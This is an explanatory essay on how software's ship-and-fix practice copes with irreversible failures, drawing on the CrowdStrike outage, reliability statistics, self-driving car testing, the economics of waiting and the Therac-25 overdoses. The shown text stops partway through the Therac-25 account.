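# How software's ship-and-fix practice handles failures that cannot be undone

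## What is ship-and-fix, and what does it assume about failure?

Ship-and-fix is the practice of releasing software before its makers know all its serious faults, then fixing the faults that appear in use. Most consumer and business software is released this way. The practice is workable because software, unlike a bridge, costs almost nothing to copy and, once customers are online, almost nothing to deliver. A company that has corrected one copy can therefore correct them all the same afternoon.

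Companies have since used ship-and-fix in cars, hospitals and artificial intelligence. Developers of language models call their version iterative deployment. Whether the practice suits these fields depends on conditions that website makers could mostly take for granted.

### From boxed disks to continuous release

In *Safer, Not Later*, an engineer's defence of fast release, Glyph (2023) describes an older industry that sold programs in boxes about once a year. Programmers spent the first months of each cycle adding experimental code that crashed often, and the last months testing and fixing it. Glyph retells a story about the first Microsoft Word for Windows, in which a programmer who had to calculate the height of a line of text wrote code that always gave the answer 12, and waited for the bug report. Engineers concluded from such projects that a fault costs more to repair the longer it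 goes undiscovered. This is a reason to find faults early, and releasing a program to users is one way to find them.

Two changes shortened the wait. The first was agile development, a family of methods that spread in the 2000s. Teams built in cycles of a few weeks and showed users working software after each one, instead of completing a full specification first. The second was the web, where a company ran the program on its own machines instead of shipping it in a box, and users got the newest version by reloading the page. Teams then adopted continuous delivery, the practice of keeping a program ready for release at all times by testing every change automatically. Its furthest form is continuous deployment, which *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) defines as sending a steady stream of small updates into live use.

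Facebook came to represent ship-and-fix. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Software Development Dilemma* quotes Pedram Keyani, whose bug fix, written in a programming language new to Keyani, went out to 25 million people at the end of Keyani's second day there in 2007. For many years the company updated its website three times a day, with 500 to 700 changes in a typical day, according to Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale*. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the culture to investors in the *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (2012), which included the saying "Move fast and break things". Inside Higher Ed reproduced the letter's explanation that people who never break anything are probably not moving fast enough.

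Engineers understood the motto more narrowly than the public did. Glyph took it to have an unspoken first half, roughly "once you have made breakage safe enough". If someone wants to delay a release because they know of a defect, the team should finish the work. If they see a risk that the team has no defence against, the team should build the defence first. The motto applies only when they are nervous and nobody can say why, and then the team should ship.

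Facebook's practices fit that reading fairly well. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, 2013) describes peer review, extensive automated testing and a culture of personal responsibility. In Facebook's *Release engineering and push karma* (2012), the company's release chief explained that each engineer also had a score, which started at four stars and could only fall. Engineers with few stars faced a higher bar for getting a change into the daily release.

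In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced Facebook's motto, "Move fast and break things", with "Move Fast With Stable Infra". The reason, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, was that stopping to fix bugs had slowed the company down, not that the bugs had harmed users. Glyph, who thinks the old motto did good in its place, says people outside engineering took it to mean that no safety mechanisms were necessary.

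### How a team handles a failure

In a staged rollout, a team releases a new version to a small share of users first and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. *Canarying Releases* describes Google's own routine in detail and gives an example in which the new version, called the "canary", receives 5% of traffic while the old version handles the rest. If the canary were a new version of an online shop's pricing service and failed on 20% of its requests, the overall failure rate would be 1%.

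Monitoring software compares the two groups. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the other group's, the system pauses the release and rolls back to the previous version. Without rollback, the team would have to find the defect, patch it and release again while customers kept seeing errors. Undoing the latest change is usually a good first response because, in Google's experience, new code and new configuration trigger most incidents (events in which a system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it). Small releases also make the cause easier to find because they contain fewer changes. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

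Google's *Embracing Risk* describes an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a team will accept. If a service must answer 99.999% of queries correctly in a quarter, its budget is the remaining 0.001%, and a fault that fails 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of it. Developers may release while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases pause while the team works on testing and a more resilient design.

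Google's engineers treat the reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because each gain in reliability may cost a hundred times more than the last. In their example, a service earns $1 million. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% lets another 0.09% of requests succeed, which is worth $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that.

After a significant incident, the team writes a post-mortem, a record of what happened, why, and what will stop it from happening again. Google's *Postmortem Culture* calls for one after any data loss or monitoring failure. The review is blameless, meaning its writers assume that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Google credits healthcare and avionics with the idea. At a company meeting in 2014, thousands of employees applauded an engineer whose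 release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had rolled back the release at once and then told everyone what had happened.

Ship-and-fix is a good system for most software, and the usual alternative, waiting, has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Glyph points out that some faults appear only when real people use a program, so postponing a release does not by itself reveal them. A shop that forbids changes during the holiday season cannot repair a fault that shows up only when more than 10,000 customers arrive at once. Slower work might make a service more reliable, but customers would notice little of the improvement because their own phones and networks fail more often than the service does.

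Ship-and-fix assumes that people can keep up with the changes. In *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that organisations are aiming for productivity gains of up to fourfold from AI coding assistants, and that human review cannot grow as fast as the volume of machine-written code.

### Five assumptions

Ship-and-fix works when a team notices a failure quickly, can trace its cause, limit its reach, and reverse it, and spends less on repairing it than it would have spent on preventing it. Any one of these conditions can be missing even when the others are met.

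Monitoring detects only the failures that someone thought to measure. Google's engineers describe a contacts application that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. A simple count of failed requests would count this as a success because the server answered. Monitoring can also miss harm that takes time to appear. A program that sets drug doses slightly too high could pass through an entire staged rollout before the first patient fell ill.

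Tracing a failure is easy when two groups of users differ by one small change. It is harder when the new version can disturb machines still running the old one, when several causes contribute, or when, as sometimes happens, no part has broken at all. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

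A canary release to 5% of users limits the damage to about 5% of users only if the damage stays with the people who received the new version. If one of them can copy something and pass it on, such as a secret document or an AI model's weights, releasing it to 5% of users is much the same as releasing it to everyone.

Rolling back a release restores the earlier version of the program but does not undo what the newer version did while it was running. Google's engineers would take the contacts service down entirely while they worked on the leak, because no later version can make a stranger forget the contacts they saw. They would not do this for missing pictures. Irreversible harm is harm that no later repair, refund or rollback can undo, and death is the clearest example.

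The $900 calculation holds because the losses are small and numerous, and the company bears them itself. If failures mainly harm other people, repairing them afterward can look cheap to the company however serious the harm. A quarterly allowance of failures makes no sense when a single failure can kill someone.

### Reliability and safety

A system is reliable if it does what its makers specified, and safe if it does not cause harm. A broken machine is often dangerous, but a program can also cause harm while following its specification perfectly.

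Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google described an example in a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. One Google program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of services that use too little. In 2021 it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller allowance. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice that a cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

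For those weeks the system was in what safety engineers call a hazard, a state that can lead to harm regardless of which fault caused it. A hazard can last a long time before any harm occurs, which gives engineers a chance to find and remove it. If somebody had noticed the pending cut on the last day, the episode would have been a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

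Falzone and Treynor Sloss conclude that Google's older methods are no longer enough. Some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now have "error budgets of zero". Their teams have begun to search for hazards in advance with a method from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. The two report that this took some weeks of engineering time per system and found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to trouble. They do not say how many would otherwise have become outages, so the figure is better evidence that hazards are common than that the method prevents accidents.

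Industries whose products can kill have other tools, including interlocks, recalls and safety cases. An interlock is an independent mechanism that blocks a dangerous state even when the main control fails, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when someone opens its door. The makers of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that killed or gravely injured six people, left out safeguards that its predecessors had. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a product already in use, and for a product that runs on software it may be only an update. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

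Regulators in these fields generally want the evidence before anyone uses the product. Increment's *Inside the complex world of life-saving software* (2018) describes an international standard that sorts medical software by the worst harm it could cause: no injury, non-serious injury, or a threat to life. Software in the last class needs far more documentation. All this takes time, which is a drawback when the change is a repair. Thor Myklebust, who works on railway software, told the magazine that six months can pass between writing the last line of code and using it on the track, and he thought a week or so should be enough. Myklebust and Tor Stålhane have written a book on combining agile methods with safety cases.

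### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Its engineers noticed quickly and found the cause, so the first two assumptions held, but the other three did not.

The software has two parts, a program called the sensor and the frequent content updates it reads, which describe new kinds of attack. The sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file for one type of content listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and all the early content had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the sensor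 never tried to read a 21st input. One of the updates of 19 July required a specific value in that field. An automatic checker had passed the update because it was also written for 21 fields. When the sensor tried to read the 21st input, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

The hazard had existed since CrowdStrike released that version of the sensor on 28 February, nearly five months earlier. Four previous updates of the same type had caused no problems. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the company's reasons for trusting the new update. They were poor evidence because none of them had used the field where the fault lay.

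CrowdStrike staged its releases of sensor code. Its own staff received a new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage content updates, which it classed as configuration data and sent out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A customer who waits a day for an update is exposed for that day. But Google's engineers list configuration changes, along with new code, among the triggers of most incidents, and a kernel crash is equally severe whichever one causes it.

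CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The rollback protected machines that had not yet connected, but it could not repair those that had already crashed, because they could not start normally and download a fix. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy as starting each machine in a restricted "safe mode" and deleting the file. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

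Many of the machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. Delta Air Lines estimated that cancelled flights cost it more than $500 million, and it sought damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The American Hospital Association told members on the day of the outage that some hospitals had noticed little, while others were delaying, diverting or cancelling procedures (*CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*, 2024). Some local emergency call centres were also down. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent visits but kept emergency care open (TechTarget, *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*).

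The best count of the CrowdStrike outage's effect on hospitals comes from a 2025 study in a JAMA journal, which found network disruptions at 759 of them, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. That number does not show whether any patient came to lasting harm.

CrowdStrike made many changes within weeks. Its build tools now reject a mismatch in the number of fields, and its tests include a specific value in every field. The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Rather like an interlock, this stops the same kind of crash even if the checker passes bad content again. Content updates now go to a canary group and then to wider and wider groups, with a wait at each stage, and customers can decide when and where to accept them. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

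Staging is probably the most valuable of these changes because it guards against faults nobody has thought of yet, provided they appear early. The July fault crashed machines almost at once, so a small canary group would very likely have exposed it. The changes did less to make repair easier. The sensor still loads early in the start-up process, and CrowdStrike wrote that Windows needed significant further work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft called a meeting of security companies and government officials for that September to discuss how to prevent another such outage. If a fault caused no symptoms during any stage of the rollout and then stopped machines from starting, someone might still have to repair them one at a time.

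## When does learning from failures in use stop working?

### Harm before a patch

A team that repairs faults after release has to accept the harm each fault does before its repair arrives. Three numbers determine how much to expect:

expected harm = probability of harm per use × uses per day × days until the repair

Suppose a product harms one person in every 100,000 uses, people use it a million times a day, and the team takes ten days to repair it. The fault harms ten people a day, or 100 before the repair. If each of them loses an afternoon's work, an apology and a refund will probably be enough. If each of them dies, the repair can prevent further deaths but can't undo those 100.

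The count of days starts when the fault reaches users, not when somebody reports it. If a dosing error takes three months to make patients ill and the repair takes another ten days, the total is 1,000 people, compared with 100 for the ten days of repair alone. If users can copy the product and pass it on, no repair ends the count. A quick response also can't make up for large numbers elsewhere in the formula, as CrowdStrike showed when it withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes.

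If a staged rollout limits the example product to 1% of users, it gets 10,000 uses a day, and the expected harm over ten days falls from 100 people to one. But there is about a 37% chance that all 100,000 uses pass without harm, and a team that sees no harm in ten days will widen the release to everyone. If the team then needs ten more days to repair the fault, the fault harms 100 people. Averaged over both outcomes, the staged release harms about 38 people.

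Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that a single case is enough to stop the release, and one ill patient among thousands may look like chance. Staging is far better at catching common faults. A fault that occurs in one use in 100 would appear about 1,000 times in the same ten days.

### What a clean record shows

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three says that if N trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. A product that fails with probability p per use gets through N uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. This is close to e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN reaches about 3. If the failure rate were higher than about 3/N, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time.

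In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who had done 100 operations without a complication could still have a true complication rate of 3%.

In the example above, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean uses, so the 1% stage would have to last 30 days instead of ten. Only one such fault in 20 would slip through. But if the product is that dangerous, it will harm three people on average during those 30 days. That average stays the same whatever rate the team wants to rule out, because a rate ten times lower takes a test ten times longer. Three crashed browsers are a small harm for what the team learns, but a team that cannot accept even one failure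 cannot use this kind of test.

The rule assumes that the product and the way people use it stay the same, but ship-and-fix deliberately changes the product. A team that sends a new version to 1% of users every week collects only 70,000 uses of each version, which can at best show that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 23,000. Evidence from the previous version is still useful if the change was small, but how useful is a matter of judgement. That judgement can be wrong, as CrowdStrike's failure after four uneventful updates shows.

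The rule can reasonably be criticized as too strict because it ignores what people knew before the trials began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the clean record with that earlier knowledge, and that deliberately cautious upper limits can backfire when used in a later decision. Its argument is surely right for a small variation on a familiar operation, but people have less earlier knowledge about a new kind of product. Reasonable people will start from very different estimates, and a short clean record won't bring them into agreement.

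### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied similar arithmetic to programs that control aircraft and industrial plants. Designers of such systems typically had to keep the probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A 1 in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission means one failure in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. By the rule of three, they would have to run the copies for three times as long without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met that standard.

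Repairing the program along the way doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers ran a program until it failed, removed the bug and started again. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Engineers have mathematical models for projecting this trend, and if it continued, the program would meet the strict requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Each round of repair tends to remove the bugs that are easiest to find, so the next one takes longer.

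Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than chance would produce. For very reliable systems, testing can't rule out shared faults. If two versions share a fault that appears once in ten million hours, engineers would most likely not see it in a century of running them.

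A system that receives one input a day is an exception if engineers can test it at ten inputs a second, because it would need little more than a year of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. For fast control systems, Butler and Finelli saw two choices and liked neither. Engineers could relax the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or stop expecting tests to confirm it.

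Popular products accumulate hours of use quickly, but only after release. A million copies running day and night collect three billion hours in about four months, enough to put the failure rate below one in a billion hours. The public supplies those hours, so the company has to decide whether to release the product before it has the evidence that was supposed to inform that decision.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

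Self-driving cars are a clear example of this difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

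This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. More useful claims require more driving. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because smaller differences are harder to detect.

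Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the same fleet could drive that far in two months. The injury record can be used to predict the death record if the same faults cause both, but not if the cars have few minor collisions and very occasionally do something lethal that a person would never do.

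In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange among safety engineers, Jones complained that Kalra and Paddock had used simplistic assumptions in a basic formula. Jones quotes Strigini defending their conclusion for cases where accident-free distance is the only evidence. Strigini also noted that the calculation assumes the system and its conditions do not change. Makers of self-driving cars update them often, so they are in a worse position than the formula suggests unless they have other evidence.

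Simulation is the obvious alternative to learning from failures in use. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that a simulator that differs from the real world can underestimate the risk. They also describe a "curse of rarity", in which most available data contain almost no information about the rare events that matter. They propose proving that a system's overall risk is below a stated limit, then lowering the limit in steps. This is more realistic than proving that no accident can happen, though the proof would still depend on how accurately it models the roads and the people on them.

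Kalra and Paddock also thought that uncertainty would remain whatever methods the industry used. They recommended pilot programmes, and rules that regulators would revise on a schedule as evidence came in. Much of the evidence has since come from use, as driverless fleets have built up crash records on public roads.

### The value of waiting

If use is risky and testing is slow, a company might wait. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is the better choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural land that people can develop now or later but can never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if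 they don't mind risk. Averages leave out the value of being able to learn more and then choose differently, which economists call quasi-option value.

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 150.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
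| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, deploy if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Deploy now, with harm that stops after a first loss of 15 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 | 16.5 |
| Try it on 1% of users, learn the truth, deploy to all if safe | 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 | 8.94 |

Deploying now is worth 3, so it looks acceptable on its own. Waiting gives up a period's benefit but is worth 9, because the company never releases the dangerous version. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, measures the advantage of waiting against the best choice one could commit to today, which here gives 9 − 3 = 6.

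The argument allows for irreversible steps. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against the benefits. In the example, deploying at once is better if the chance of danger is below 1 in 16, but that chance is the number people are least likely to know.

When the company can stop the harm early, deploying is worth 16.5, so waiting is a mistake. This is the ordinary case for ship-and-fix. The first loss of 15 may be just as permanent as the loss of 150. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. The answer in the example changes because of how much is lost before anyone can act.

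The company also has to learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without developing the land from information that only development can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is oil. If only deployment reveals whether the product is dangerous, a company that waits one period learns nothing. With one period of benefit left, deploying would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so the company would not deploy and would end with zero. Immediate deployment is better, at 3, and the 1% trial is better than both.

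Attanasi and Montesano (2010) developed this case further in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*. They assumed that a larger trial is more likely to yield the information, as deeper drilling is more likely to find oil, and showed that it is often best to develop only part of the resource. Staged rollouts rest on similar reasoning.

The trial's value of 8.94 rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the trial always reveals the danger. If it misses the danger 37% of the time, as the ten-day stage described earlier does, and the company then releases the product to everyone, the value falls to about 3.4, hardly better than deploying to everyone at once. The second is that a trial on 1% of users risks only 1% of the loss. If the harm can spread from the trial group to everyone else, the company takes the whole risk for a hundredth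 of the first period's benefit, and the trial is worth about −5.9, which is worse than cancelling the product.

Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between what can be learned before acting and what can be learned only by acting also applies to software faults. A company gains something by delaying release when testing can find the fault, as CrowdStrike could have found its missing input field on a test machine. But no laboratory would fully reproduce what millions of strangers do with a new product. To learn about faults that depend on such use, a company has to find another source of information, or accept a trial and limit the harm it can do.

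### The dispute over trial and error

Delay can do permanent harm too. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on controls cannot be recovered, but neither can the chance to prevent warming that happens while governments wait for better science. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, based a general case for trial and error on the harm done by inaction. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived that standard.

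Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, recovering from harms that nobody foresaw. People can imagine far more harms than actually happen, and a society that tries to prevent them all uses up the resources it will need to recover from the one it missed. The cost of prevention also drives out small firms, so that a few large organisations end up making the same mistake together. Contemporary Thinkers summarises Wildavsky's warning that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record may lead people to use one they know much less about.

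RAND researchers made a similar argument about cars in 2017. According to Courthouse News, co-author David Groves said that if people can accept early self-driving cars that make some mistakes, but fewer than human drivers, developers can use early deployment to improve the cars faster while also saving lives. If every car in the United States drove itself and caused 10% fewer deaths than people do, each year of delay would mean more than 3,000 additional deaths. But it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to establish that the cars make fewer mistakes than people do.

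Wildavsky is right that safety comes partly from experience and that caution can kill, but the steam engine is a poor guide to rare and permanent failures. When a boiler burst, it killed the people nearby, but other engineers could learn from it. Resilience requires survivors with the means to recover and errors frequent enough to learn from. Wildavsky accepted part of this. The 1979 letter still supports guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and the publisher's summary of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety* says that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

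The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he pointed to two features of systems such as nuclear plants. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, so small faults combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, Perrow argued that serious accidents are built into the structure of any system with both features. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

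Perrow's theory explains why repair can disappoint when failures are rare. Engineers fix the combination of faults that caused the last accident, and the next accident involves a different one. The theory is less useful for deciding which systems to build, because an "inevitable" accident might come once in ten years or once in 10,000. The practical advice is to limit the damage an accident can do. *Risky business*, a review of a later Perrow book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Perrow expected little from organisations and wanted society to make itself less vulnerable to catastrophe. Wildavsky, who trusted trial and error much more, had also warned against concentrating risk in a few large organisations.

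Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the greenhouse effect and damage to the ozone layer. They agreed with Wildavsky that people usually solve complicated problems by making mistakes and correcting them, but found several reasons this works badly for such hazards. A mistake may affect the whole planet or be impossible to reverse. There may be too many hazards to watch; more than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use at the time. Feedback may also be slow. Convincing evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

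Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators had developed a surprisingly sensible approach, though regulators often applied it incompletely. Under this approach, regulators first put protections in place, including some that limit the damage if prevention fails. Where they are uncertain, they assume the worst and relax the precautions later. They test for dangers instead of waiting for victims, and they give the most serious risks priority. With the protections in place, they then learn from experience.

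Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain how American reactors had run for more than two decades without serious harm to public health. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Taken alone, 20 years without a catastrophe is compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 14%. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet.

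The two-period example better supports their advice. A safeguard that cuts the possible loss from 150 to 15 raises the value of immediate deployment from 3 to 16.5, above the 9 from waiting. The company has to know what kind of loss to limit, and the safeguard has to work the first time, but the company doesn't need to know how likely the danger is or detect it in a small trial.

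## What happened with the Therac-25, and why did the early fixes fail?

The Therac-25 is the best-known case of a company leaving out safeguards that limit harm and then trying to compensate with repairs. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built this radiotherapy machine in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. AECL at first denied that the machine could have caused three of them, and each of its early repairs addressed one suspected fault. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

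### A machine with two beams

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons to form a beam that destroys tumours. The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, used for tumours near the surface, magnets spread the electrons to a safe concentration before they reached the patient. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener. The flattener evened out the X-rays but absorbed so much of them that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

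A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, called field light, the beam was supposed to stay off while a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where it would fall. The basic hazard of such a machine is that the strong beam used for X-rays can come on with no target or flattener between it and the patient.

AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both added a computer to an older accelerator that could run without one, and kept the older machine's hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. Leveson and Turner thought other companies were making the same choice because they doubted that hardware backups were worth the money, or trusted software more than hardware. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in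 *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had that much confidence in software.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from the older models. When AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, it left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

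Operators got used to error messages. A serious fault suspended treatment until the operator reset the machine, but a lesser fault only paused it, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times. Many messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that she had been taught that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

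### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and a normal single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
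| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but much lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer; minor disability after surgery |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

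These estimates are rough, because clinics that later re-created the faults measured very different doses on different machines.

In Marietta, the patient felt intense heat and told the technician that she had been burned, but the technician replied that this was impossible. The machine's printing feature was off, so there is no printed record of the treatment. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers answered that it could not. About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a matching red mark on the patient's back, as though the beam had gone through her. Her doctors had no satisfactory explanation, and she sued the hospital and AECL that autumn.

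In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". The operator pressed P, which was standard practice, and the same thing happened. After five attempts the machine suspended treatment, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. Six more patients were treated on it that day. The first patient had complained of a burning, tingling shock, and three days later she returned in pain with a swollen hip. The hospital then took the machine out of service and told AECL, which suspected a faulty switch on the turntable.

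The first Yakima patient developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment. Leveson and Turner mention no error message. The staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. Slots in the trays that held the machine's beam-blocking equipment could have made the pattern, but the hospital had already thrown the trays away. The hospital wrote to AECL at the end of January 1986. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

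In Tyler, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed 6 of 202 units of radiation delivered. She pressed P to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second exposure hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that something was wrong until he pounded on the door.

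AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine and could not reproduce the message. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they said AECL knew of no overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got Malfunction 54 again. The intercom now worked, and she heard him moaning. Hager took the machine out of service and practised with her until they could produce the message at will. They found that the overdose occurred when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL could not reproduce it the next day until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

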